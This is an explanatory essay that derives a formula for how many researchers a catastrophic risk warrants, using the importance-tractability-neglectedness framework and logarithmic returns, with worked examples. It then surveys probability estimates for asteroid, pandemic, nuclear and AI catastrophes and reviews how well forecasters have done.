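# How Many Researchers a Low-Probability Catastrophic Risk Should Receive

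## The question and the quantities it turns on

A catastrophic risk is the chance that an event will kill a large share of humanity within a stated period. The narrower term "existential risk" covers only extinction or permanent collapse. Governments, universities and charities employ people to make such events less likely, and must decide how many to employ.

Catastrophic risks differ greatly in probability. In *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, Lewis (2023) puts the chance of a "planet killer" asteroid strike at between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Estimates for an AI catastrophe are far higher, even among sceptics. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope have argued against the usual reasons for expecting AI systems to seize power, yet they still put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%, according to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice.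 If the chance is one in a million for the asteroid and one in a hundred for the takeover, and either would kill all eight billion people now alive, how many people should work on each?

We can start with expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. It is 8,000 deaths for the asteroid and 80 million for the takeover. The takeover's expected loss is 10,000 times larger, but that ratio alone doesn't determine how many researchers each risk should get. The answer also depends on how much work is left to do. Astronomers can search for asteroids with telescopes, and once they have catalogued the large ones, there is not much left to find. Nobody knows how much work it would take to make advanced AI safe. We also need to consider how many people already work on each risk and what new researchers would otherwise do with their time.

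The usual unit for that time is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full working time for a year, or the same amount split among part-timers. The opportunity cost of an FTE is the value of what the researcher would have done in the best alternative job. If an epidemiologist leaves malaria control to study engineered pandemics, the opportunity cost is the lives they would have saved from malaria.

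The harm in expected loss is less settled than it looks in the arithmetic above. Barrett (2017) found published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe that ranged from $10 billion to infinity, partly because definitions of "global catastrophe" differed. The arithmetic above is conservative because it counts only people now alive. Including the generations that extinction would prevent makes the harm far larger.

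### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Most attempts to compare problems of this kind use three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky developed the scheme around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project for finding good causes to fund, as the EA Forum's *ITN framework* recounts. GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky's version was a set of qualitative criteria. The quantitative version, which 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out, defines the factors so that they multiply to give the good that one extra person does:

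$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{share of problem solved}}{\text{proportional increase in effort}} \times \frac{\text{proportional increase in effort}}{\text{extra person}}$$

The first fraction in the product is importance, which 80,000 Hours calls scale, and it measures how much better the world would be if the problem went away. The second is tractability, or solvability, which here means the share of a risk that each doubling of the workforce removes. The third is neglectedness, or how much one recruit enlarges the field relative to its current size, which is a tenth for a field of ten people and a ten-thousandth for a field of 10,000.

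As an invented example of how the factors interact, suppose 100 people work on the asteroid and 1,000 on AI takeover. Suppose also that doubling the asteroid workforce would cut the asteroid risk by 10%, while doubling the AI workforce would cut the takeover risk by 1%.

| | Asteroid | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 80 million |
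| People already at work | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of risk removed by doubling | 10% | 1% |
| Expected deaths averted by doubling | 800 | 800,000 |
| Expected deaths averted per added post | 8 | 800 |

The gap of 10,000 in expected loss has shrunk to a gap of 100 in what an added post achieves. (The bottom row is an average over the whole doubling, with each post filled throughout the period. If returns diminish, the next recruit does somewhat better than the average and the last one somewhat worse.)

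The equation is true by construction, since the middle terms cancel. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) points out that it holds whatever the relation between total effort and total results, so by itself it gives no information about the prospects for further work. All the information comes from the numbers people put in, and tractability is the hardest of these to estimate.

There is an argument that tractability matters less than the other two. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, modelled research as a search for a solution that might turn up after a little more work or only after a great deal. Let *z* be the total effort spent so far, *B* the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, and *k*/*z* the extra chance of success this year from one more unit of effort. The expected benefit of that unit is then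 *kB*/*z*, in which *B* is importance, 1/*z* is neglectedness and *k* is tractability. Cotton-Barratt assumed that each doubling of total effort is equally likely to bring the solution. If there is a probability *p* of success by the time effort reaches some level *y*, then

$$k = \frac{p}{\ln(y/z)}$$

Because of the logarithm, large errors in estimating difficulty have a small effect on *k*. Someone who expects an even chance of success once total effort has grown a hundredfold gets a *k* of about 0.11, while someone who thinks it must grow ten-thousandfold gets about 0.054, half as much.

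Cotton-Barratt states that the result holds only if the problem is plausibly soluble and possibly easy. For a perpetual motion machine, *p* is close to zero, so tractability is too. Travel to other stars may be possible but is certainly not close, so the assumption about doublings fails. The condition plausibly holds for asteroids. People disagree about whether research can remove much of the risk of AI takeover, so the logarithm is less reliable for the risk whose estimates are most uncertain.

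Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* reports that the organization's staff have also come to put less weight on tractability and significantly more on importance, because they found tractability hard to judge even a few years ahead. To illustrate neglectedness, it compares cancer with tuberculosis. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people but receives about 100 times as much research money (over $80 billion a year against $800 million), or about twelve times as much per death. These figures do not prove that the next tuberculosis researcher would achieve more than the next cancer researcher, since a field can be small because everyone who looked at it found nothing useful to do. 80,000 Hours accepts this, and treats neglect as a good sign only where others have passed over a problem for bad reasons, such as not caring about the people it affects.

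### The world's total, the next recruit and the particular person

"How many people should work on this?" can mean how many should work on it worldwide, whether one more should join now, or whether a particular person should. People confuse these questions, and their answers can conflict.

Medicine is a familiar case. The United States plainly needs a very large number of doctors, but it already has over 850,000, as 80,000 Hours points out. Because that total is roughly adequate, one more doctor makes little difference. Less intuitively, one more recruit can also add comparatively little to a field that is far too small.

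Suppose an easy risk and a hard risk each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing all 8 billion people, and ten people work on each. Removing the easy risk would take 100 people and removing the hard risk would take 100,000, with everyone working on a given risk contributing equally. Each recruit then averts 800,000 expected deaths on the easy risk and 800 on the hard one, so anyone free to choose should work on the easy risk. But 800 lives is still far more than almost any other career saves, so the world should want all 100,000 posts on the hard risk filled. The hard risk is therefore 99,990 people short, while the easy risk is only 90 short.

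So a harder risk can warrant more researchers in total even though the next recruit does less good, but only up to a point. If the hard risk took a billion people to remove, each would avert less than a tenth of a death, and nearly all of them would do more good elsewhere. Finding that point requires a formula for the best workforce size that weighs how much risk each added worker removes against the good that worker would otherwise do.

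Equal shares are a simplification, because in real fields a recruit's value depends on who is there to work with. In late 2025 MATS, which trains newcomers to AI safety research, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in that field. It concluded that organisations lacked senior researchers to supervise junior ones, and that this was keeping promising candidates out. Interviews with employers are evidence about what limits hiring this year, but they don't show how big the field should be. A field short of supervisors might need thousands more people and still gain little from the next graduate who applies. An experienced supervisor would add their own work plus that of the juniors whom organisations could then hire.

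The average recruit's impact is a poor guide to any particular person's. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, and that someone who finds the work totally demotivating will have almost none. A person's impact also depends on what they would do otherwise and whether somebody nearly as good would take the post if they turned it down. A mathematician and a nurse can therefore agree on every number in the table above and rightly make different choices.

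### Two probabilities

The chance that a given worker's effort prevents a catastrophe is usually far smaller than the chance that the catastrophe happens. In the example of the hard risk, the catastrophe has a probability of one in a hundred, and each worker lowers that probability by one in ten million.

On 80,000 Hours' scoring system, one extra person working on a problem with a very high score reduces existential risk by about one in 100,000, and one working on a problem eight points lower reduces it by about one in a billion. The organization calls these figures extremely approximate and advises against relying on them. Even the smaller reduction, applied to the chance that eight billion people die, would save eight lives in expectation.

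Such a reduction can be certain but small, as when an inspector checks one more laboratory. It can also come from a tiny chance that a worker makes a discovery that eliminates the danger. The two have the same expected value, though a cautious person might not value them equally.

Lewis reports that some people put a risk at only one in 1,000 and conclude that working on it would mean falling for Pascal's wager. This confuses the two probabilities. A one-in-1,000 chance that everyone dies is not remote by the standards of ordinary safety work. Lewis gives the example of aviation, where a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours and an engine failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. A pilot who skipped refresher training would probably cope even if an engine did fail, so a single training session changes the chance of a crash by much less than one in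 a million. Airlines still require the training, and passengers are glad they do.

The comparison is good but limited, because airlines can learn from millions of flights a year that training and spare engines work, and nobody has a comparable record for preventing human extinction. The tiny probability that a pilot's training will prevent a disaster is therefore based on observed frequencies, while the one for an AI safety researcher is a judgement. Whether anyone should act on very small probabilities at all is a separate dispute, which philosophers discuss as Pascal's mugging.

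### Why markets undersupply the work

Economists call protection from a global catastrophe a public good because it covers everyone, whoever pays for it, and one person's protection doesn't reduce anyone else's. Suppose a programme to deflect asteroids were worth $5 to each of eight billion people. Its total value would be $40 billion, but a company could not sell it. No customer would pay more than $5, and most would pay nothing because they would get the same protection if others paid.

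Governments can tax their citizens to get round this, but they face a milder version of the same problem with one another. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so about 96% of the lives that an American programme protects are foreign. Future generations are also affected but cannot pay or vote. AI companies have a private incentive to make products that behave as intended, and laboratories have one to avoid infecting their own staff. These incentives are too weak for the worst outcomes, because a company can lose no more than it owns, however many people die.

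### Who counts as a researcher

A count of researchers means little without a definition of who is counted. The standard definitions come from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the handbook that national statistical offices use for research surveys. It separates researchers from technicians and support staff, and full-time equivalents (FTE) from headcount. UNESCO's *Goal 9*, a guide to the United Nations' figures on research staff, uses the manual's wording to define researchers as "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge" and FTE as the hours they actually spend on research divided by the hours people conventionally work.

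An institute might have ten full-time scientists, twenty professors who each work there one day a week, six technicians and four administrators. It would have 30 researchers by headcount and 14 by full-time equivalent (FTE). Including the technicians and administrators raises the figures to 40 and 24. All four figures are correct, and the largest is nearly three times the smallest.

A further difficulty is that much of the work on catastrophic risks goes on under other names. A vaccine chemist may do more against pandemics than someone with "biosecurity" in their job title. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, by people who are consciously working on the problem, and allows for the rest when it estimates tractability. Either a narrow or a broad count can work if the same one is used for both the headcount and the effect of doubling it. Suppose 100 people work on a risk directly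 and another 9,900 contribute in passing. Doubling the 100 might remove very little of the risk, while doubling all 10,000 should remove a good deal more but takes 10,000 recruits instead of 100. Someone who combines the small headcount from one source with the large effect of doubling from another will overstate the value of a recruit a hundredfold.

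## How probability and tractability give a number of researchers

In the invented example above, doubling the 1,000 people who work on AI takeover averted 800 expected deaths per added post. The next doubling would take 2,000 recruits to achieve the same total, so each would avert only 400. A field reaches its best size when the next recruit's work is worth no more than that recruit costs. Five quantities determine where that happens:

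- *p*, the probability of the event over a stated period, given the present workforce
- *V*, the loss if the event occurs, expressed in money
- *f*, the tractability, or the fraction of the risk that each doubling of the workforce removes
- *N*, the workforce in FTE
- *c*, the cost of one researcher for the whole period, which should include the value of what they would otherwise have done

### Deriving the formula

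The expected loss is *pV*. One doubling of the workforce removes a fraction *f* of it, so a doubling is worth *pfV*. The derivation assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that every doubling is worth the same, whether the field grows from 10 people to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. Cotton-Barratt argues that this holds roughly for research fields in the middle of their productive range. A workforce that grows from its present size *N*₀ to *N* doubles log₂(*N*/*N*₀) times, so

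$$\text{total benefit} = pfV \log_2\frac{N}{N_0}$$

One extra person is a small part of a doubling. In a field of 1,000, the next recruit supplies about 1/693 of a doubling. The share is a little more than 1/1,000 because early recruits enlarge the field by a larger proportion than later ones do. For a field of any size the share is 1/(*N* ln 2), where ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. The marginal researcher, the next person to join, is therefore worth

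$$\frac{pfV}{N \ln 2}$$

This value falls as *N* rises, while the cost stays at *c*. Hiring is worthwhile until the two are equal, which gives the best size, *N*\*:

$$N^* = \frac{pfV}{c \ln 2}$$

The best size doesn't depend on the present workforce *N*₀, so a field of ten people and a field of 10,000 have the same target if *p*, *f*, *V* and *c* are the same for both. Multiplying the best size by *c* gives the total wage bill, which is about 1.44 times the value of one doubling.

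### A worked example

Suppose a risk has a 1% chance of occurring over ten years, and each doubling of the workforce removes 1% of it. The event would kill all 8 billion people. If each life counts for $1 million, *V* is $8,000 trillion. A researcher costs $300,000 a year, or $3 million for the ten years. These inputs are illustrative, and people disagree about the first by several orders of magnitude. One doubling is then worth $800 billion, and

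$$N^* = \frac{\$800\text{ billion}}{\$3\text{ million} \times 0.693} \approx 385{,}000$$

If 1,000 people already work on the risk, one more researcher lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in seven million. That averts 1,150 expected deaths, a benefit worth $1.15 billion at $1 million per life. With 385,000 people already working on it, one more researcher lowers the chance by one in 2.7 billion and averts three expected deaths. That benefit is worth $3 million, which equals the cost of the researcher.

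Most of the risk remains even with 385,000 researchers. Growing from 1,000 people to that number takes 8.6 doublings, which cut the risk from 1% to about 0.91%. This averts nearly 7 million expected deaths for about $1.15 trillion, so the programme as a whole is worth about six times its cost. The only reason not to hire more is that the next 385,000 people would reduce the risk by no more than a single earlier doubling did.

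The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | Best workforce |
|---|---|
| None | 385,000 |
| *p* = 0.1% | 38,500 |
| *p* = one in a million | 38 |
| *f* = 0.1% | 38,500 |
| *f* = 5% | 1.9 million |
| $10 million per life | 3.8 million |
| *c* = $1.5 million | 769,000 |
| *c* = $6 million | 192,000 |

The number of researchers is proportional to each input, so a tenfold error in *p* produces a tenfold error in the result. Errors in different inputs multiply, so overstating *p*, *f* and the value of a life tenfold each gives a thousand times too many researchers.

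*p* and *c* should cover the same period, but they are easy to mismatch because many published estimates give the chance of a catastrophe per century. Combining a century's probability with ten years' salary would overstate the workforce about tenfold. The assumption that *c* is fixed is also less plausible for the largest answers in the table. Hiring 3.8 million researchers would require outbidding other employers of scientists, which would raise *c* and lower the target.

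### Dividing a fixed pool

A foundation or ministry usually has money for a fixed number of researchers and must divide them among several risks. If one more researcher would achieve more on one risk than on another, moving a researcher from the second to the first improves the overall result. The best division is therefore the one where one more researcher would achieve the same on every risk. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Open Philanthropy uses this principle, "equalizing marginal philanthropic returns", to divide money among causes in global health and wellbeing.

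When researchers cost the same everywhere, the principle requires *pfV*/*N* to be equal for all the risks. Each risk should then get people in proportion to its *pfV*:

$$N_i = N_{\text{total}} \times \frac{p_i f_i V_i}{\sum_j p_j f_j V_j}$$

Suppose 1,000 researchers are available to work on two risks, either of which would kill everyone if it happened. The first has a *p* of 1% and an *f* of 1%. The second has a *p* of 0.1% and an *f* of 5%. Multiplying *p* by *f* gives one in 10,000 for the first and one in 20,000 for the second, so a proportional split assigns 667 researchers to the first and 333 to the second.

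Staffing the risks in proportion to their probabilities would put 909 people on the likelier risk and 91 on the rarer one. An additional person would then achieve five times as much on the rarer risk as on the likelier one. Assigning 667 people to the likelier risk and 333 to the rarer one instead would avert about 390,000 more expected deaths. Staffing by probability works only if the risks are equal in tractability and stakes, or if their differences cancel out. If each doubling removed 20% of the rarer risk, that risk should get 667 people and the likelier one 333, even though the rarer risk is only a tenth as likely.

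Tractability can therefore change the division of researchers as much as probability can, and it is easier to manipulate because fewer people have tried to estimate it. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* begins with an imagined dispute. One person thinks cause A is 300 times larger than cause B, and the other replies that A may be 100 times less tractable, so B should get a third as much as A. The post argues that a hundredfold difference in tractability is a very strong claim about two problems that people can work on at all, although the reply's arithmetic is right.

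### Where a value for *f* could come from

80,000 Hours scores tractability on a scale from 0.01% to 100% per doubling. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, which offers descriptions rather than measurements, a doubling might remove 10–100% of a problem where progress is easy and only 1% of one where progress is slow.

Cotton-Barratt's 2014 model gives a way to work *f* out from a question that people may find easier to answer. How likely is a solution by the time total effort has grown by some factor? Let *q* be that probability (the *p* in the earlier formula for *k*, renamed here to avoid a clash) and let *y*/*z* be the factor. Multiplying *k* by ln 2 turns it into a share per doubling:

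$$f = \frac{q}{\log_2(y/z)}$$

A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so a 50% chance of success within that increase gives an *f* of 7.5%. The 1% in the worked example is much more pessimistic, since it implies only a 7% chance that the same increase would bring a solution.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* uses a baseline of a 10% chance of success per doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to gain a 10% chance of success. According to the post, most problems that can be solved in theory are at least this tractable, except those that nobody has any plan for attacking, such as teleportation. That would put the worked example near the bottom of the plausible range.

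A value of *f* from this model also needs care because *y* and *z* measure all the effort ever spent on a problem, while *N* counts the people working on it during one period. Suppose 1,000 people have worked on a risk for ten years. After another ten years, total effort would reach 20,000 researcher-years with the same staff, or 30,000 with double the staff. That 50% increase is 0.58 of a doubling, so doubling the workforce removes only a little over half as much risk as *f* implies. Past work matters a great deal when the target is close to the size of the present field, but less when the target is far larger.

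Cotton-Barratt also derives a best level of spending. A funder can spend a dollar on research now, or invest it for a year at a real interest rate *i* and spend it then. Spending now brings an expected benefit of *kB*/*z*, where *B* is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner and *k* is tractability. Waiting earns *i*. The two are equal when

$$z = \frac{kB}{i}$$

With an interest rate of 3% and a *k* of 1/15, total spending to date should be about twice the annual benefit of a solution, *B*. If *B* also grows at rate *i* and funding rises smoothly, annual spending should be about *kB*. Replacing *B* with a year's expected loss, *pV*, and *k* with *f*/ln 2 turns *kB* into the wage bill from the workforce formula. This agreement helps check the algebra, but it doesn't show that either model is true, because both assume logarithmic returns.

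### When extra work only brings a solution forward

The workforce formula assumes that each researcher removes some risk that would otherwise have remained. Cotton-Barratt points out that if a research problem is soluble, somebody will probably solve it eventually, so extra work mainly brings the solution forward. In a field with 1,000 researcher-years of work every year, one additional researcher-year brings the solution forward by a thousandth of a year, or just under nine hours.

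Cotton-Barratt's simplest formula for the expected benefit of one more unit of work is

$$\frac{qB}{R \ln(y/z)}$$

where *R* is the effort that the field currently spends each year. Cotton-Barratt applies it to nuclear fusion, assuming $5 billion of annual spending, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year and an even chance of success by the time resources have grown a hundredfold. The result is about $22 of benefit for each dollar spent. The inputs are guesses, and Cotton-Barratt presents the figure as a reason to do a more careful calculation.

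For a catastrophic risk, the value of those nine hours depends on when the danger comes. If a 1% risk is spread evenly over ten years, completely solving the problem a year sooner prevents 8 million expected deaths. A researcher who brings the solution forward by a thousandth of a year prevents 8,000. If the whole risk instead falls on a single day, such as the day a company first runs an AI system it cannot control, a solution that arrives nine hours sooner is useful only if it would otherwise have come just too late.

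*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) deals with dangers that have a deadline. The value of extra work is the probability of facing the risk multiplied by the chance that the work makes the difference. That chance is inversely proportional to the total effort made by the deadline, including effort from people who have not yet joined. A risk that may come early leaves less time for others to join, so today's researchers are a larger share of everyone who will ever work on it.

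The paper's example compares preparing for human-level AI within 20 years with preparing for it in the five decades after that. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates, and by their medians the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one. However, the later scenario would attract ten times as much work in total, and work done now was 1.5 times as relevant to the early one. Multiplying the three figures made extra work on the early scenario about three times as valuable. In a second model, where work done today attracts more work later, extra work on the later scenario was about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. Each median came from between five and eight people, and their answers varied enough to reverse the result. The example is therefore better evidence that timing can outweigh probability in general than that it does so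 for AI.

Some recent models of AI risk account for when safety research is done. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers an AI company that divides its computing power among making its models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that scales down the danger at every later date, so early work protects more than late work. In one scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. A closely related model, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), treats the productivity of safety research as unknown. At its fitted value, a month of research at the usual share of computing power removes 8.3% of every later hazard. A year at that rate would remove about 65%. These figures follow from judgements about one scenario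 rather than from observation. They do show that a researcher who starts in the first month of a ten-year period may be worth far more than one who starts in the last, a difference the workforce formula leaves out.

### Where the formula breaks

Logarithmic returns give absurd values for very small fields. If one person works on the risk in the worked example, the formula puts the value of the next recruit at more than $1 trillion. A reply to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives COVID-19 vaccines as a counterexample. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have made no appreciable difference, because neither sum could pay to distribute a vaccine to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have mattered. Another reply describes looking into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and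 finding no organisations to fund. 80,000 Hours thinks returns may increase at very small scales, but is unsure because the first people to study a problem also find out whether it is worth studying. A target of 38 people is therefore only a rough guide. For example, if a survey telescope needs 60 staff to run at all, the choice is between hiring 60 people and hiring none.

The formula also fails for problems that are nearly solved. Suppose *f* in the worked example were 10%. The formula would then ask for 3.8 million people, but ten doublings from the present 1,000 would remove the whole risk with about one million. The other 2.8 million would have nothing to do. The fault is that each doubling removes 10% of the original risk. 80,000 Hours defines tractability as the share of the *remaining* problem that a doubling solves, which gives

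$$\text{risk left} = p(1-f)^{\log_2(N/N_0)}$$

This never reaches zero, and it lowers the best workforce from 3.8 million to about 1.35 million. When *f* is 1%, it lowers it only from 385,000 to about 355,000. Neither version suits a task with a definite end. If 50 astronomers can finish a catalogue of large asteroids in ten years, 100 might finish it in five, after which no work would remain.

Research can also add to the danger. A virologist may publish a method that somebody else misuses, and work that makes an AI system safer may also make it more capable. In such cases *f* should be the net effect. If a doubling removes 1% of the risk through its findings and adds 0.4% through its side effects, *f* is 0.6% and the best workforce in the worked example falls from 385,000 to 231,000. If the side effects are larger than the benefits, adding researchers increases the risk. Gan finds that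 a company loses little by fixing the share of its computing power that goes to safety before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) applies the same test to science as a whole, weighing gains in income and health against the chance that new biology makes catastrophes possible. Under the most pessimistic forecast it uses, the returns to science are about 28% lower. They fall to zero only if biological catastrophes kill an average of 0.16% of humanity a year, the equivalent of half of humanity dying once every 320 years. That threshold is about 77 times the median estimate of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, but only about four times the estimate of specialists in the subject. Since the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of 18, a margin of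 four is not very reassuring. The result is also an average over all of science, so it gives little guidance about a laboratory that works on dangerous pathogens.

Finally, the formula treats each risk separately, although reducing one can change the value of reducing another. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) gives an example with two catastrophes that will certainly happen at a future date unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption, and averting each costs 35% of consumption. While both threaten, averting one is worth 40% of consumption, so each project passes a cost-benefit test. But averting both is worth only 60%, rather than 80%. Once society has given up 40% for the first, averting the second is worth only 33% of what remains, which is less than its cost, so society does best by averting exactly one.

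This happens because the projects are very large. Martin and Pindyck find that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning works when projects are small compared with the economy and there aren't too many of them. The 385,000 researchers in the worked example would cost about $115 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of world output, so the problem hardly arises for a single programme of that size.

Martin and Pindyck also find that the risk of a second catastrophe makes averting the first more valuable, because people who expect to be poorer gain more from each dollar saved. But a second extinction risk makes work on the first less valuable, because preventing one extinction event saves people only if the other doesn't happen. A 50% chance of the second event would halve the value of work on the first, while a 1% chance would reduce it by only 1%.

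Some kinds of protection depend on each other more directly. Detecting a new pandemic early achieves little if nobody can make a vaccine, and a vaccine factory achieves less if the warning comes late. If contributions multiply like this, *When causes multiply* recommends dividing resources in proportion to each input's output elasticity, the percentage gain in the result from a 1% increase in that input. If 1% more spending on detection improved protection by 0.6%, and 1% more on vaccines improved it by 0.3%, two-thirds of the budget should go to detection and one-third to vaccines.

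## Where the probability comes from and how far it moves the answer

The number of researchers the workforce formula gives is proportional to the probability *p*, so estimating a risk at 1% instead of 0.001% multiplies that number by a thousand. Estimates of *p* come from different kinds of evidence. Astronomers can count asteroid impacts, while people who study pandemics and nuclear war extrapolate from smaller disasters and near misses. For AI, most published figures are expert judgements.

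### Counting and extrapolating

The last asteroid known to have caused a mass extinction struck about 66 million years ago. One such impact in 66 million years is a rate of about one in 660,000 per century, slightly above the range that Lewis gives for a "planet killer". A rate based on a single event could easily be several times too high or too low, but astronomers can test their disagreements about it by dating craters and counting asteroids. They have also lowered the estimate for the coming century by finding most of the large asteroids and checking their paths.

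In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. None has ever happened, so they cannot estimate the probability from long-run frequencies. They point to near misses, trends in technology and statistical models such as power laws.

Under a power law, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. Suppose a pandemic that kills at least a million people comes once every 20 years (an invented figure). If that factor is about three, a pandemic that kills 5 billion comes once every 1,400 years, a 7% chance per century. If the factor is ten, it comes once every 100,000 years, a 0.1% chance per century. These estimates differ seventyfold, and it is hard to rule out either factor because only a handful of large pandemics are on record. A pathogen designed in a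 laboratory may not follow either pattern.

To estimate the probability of nuclear war from near misses, researchers multiply how often crises occur by the chance that a crisis escalates. Historians can supply the first number, but the second is largely a guess because no crisis between nuclear powers has yet ended in nuclear war. Among the estimates that Shulman and Thornley collect, Martin Hellman puts the chance of a war between the United States and Russia that starts with something like the Cuban Missile Crisis at 0.02–0.5% a year, or 2–39% over a century. Luisa Rodriguez pooled the views of experts and skilled forecasters and got 0.38% a year for any nuclear war between the two countries, or about 32% over a century. The philosopher Toby Ord gives about 5% per century for a "full-scale" nuclear war, and only one in 1,000 for a nuclear war from which humanity never recovers. Much of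 the spread therefore comes from people estimating different events.

Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics over the next century at about 3%. Shulman and Thornley also consider a less extreme event, in which the world's population falls by at least a tenth within a five-year period. Forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus give a 33% chance that this happens before 2100, and a 23% chance that an engineered pathogen is the cause if it does. Shulman and Thornley multiply the two to get 7.6%.

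### Asking experts about AI

In 2020, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over a century. This is the product of a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance that it causes such a catastrophe if it arrives.

The most quoted survey figure comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The question did not specify a period, so using either number in the workforce formula requires a guess about when the danger comes. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) notes that the median was 5% or 10% depending on how the question was worded.

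Superforecasters give much lower figures. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought superforecasters and specialists together to see whether either group could persuade the other. The median specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki. Debate hardly narrowed the gap. In a 2023 follow-up, the institute had 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI work together for eight weeks. Those concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group moved much towards the other.

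The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. In the panel's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. So superforecasters are not less worried than experts about every AI risk. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts gave a 0.3% chance that AI would be involved in a catastrophe by 2030, and a 2% chance that this would happen by 2050.

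Some people in the field give much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of extinction within a decade was above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gave about 50%.

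Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. Hubinger's 10% isn't based on an observed frequency, so readers shouldn't treat it like an airline's accident rate. But any decision about how many people to hire implies some view of the risk, even if no one gives a number. A stated number at least lets others check what it refers to. Shendruk's article, for example, changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half.

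### The forecasters' record on AI

The 2022 tournament also included questions about the near future, and 38 of its 172 questions now have known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for specialists.

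In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts covering the following 18 months and found the same ranking. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In December 2024, the median forecast among over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027.

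Forecasts over shorter spans have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The main error was on a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

The record on AI progress should make people trust the specialists' 3% over the superforecasters' 0.38% only a little more than before, partly because it bears mostly on the first of Ord's two factors, the chance that human-level AI arrives. Even if its arrival were certain, Ord's 10% would only double to 20%. The second factor depends on whether such systems would pursue harmful goals, whether people could stop them and how well safety research goes, and benchmark scores measure none of these. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected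 no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Forecasters can therefore misjudge AI's capabilities and still be right about its effects on the world.

Faster progress matters for timing. If Ord's 10% risk fell entirely within the coming decade instead of being spread over a century, the best workforce for that decade would be almost ten times larger.

There is also no direct way to score these estimates. If a decade passes without a catastrophe, someone who gave it a 1% chance and someone who gave it 0.001% both look right, and an observer should change the odds of one view against the other by only about 1%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), written before the tournament, that slow feedback and a lack of good proxies make forecasting contests badly suited to such risks. The results so far support them, since the Forecasting Research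 Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risk.

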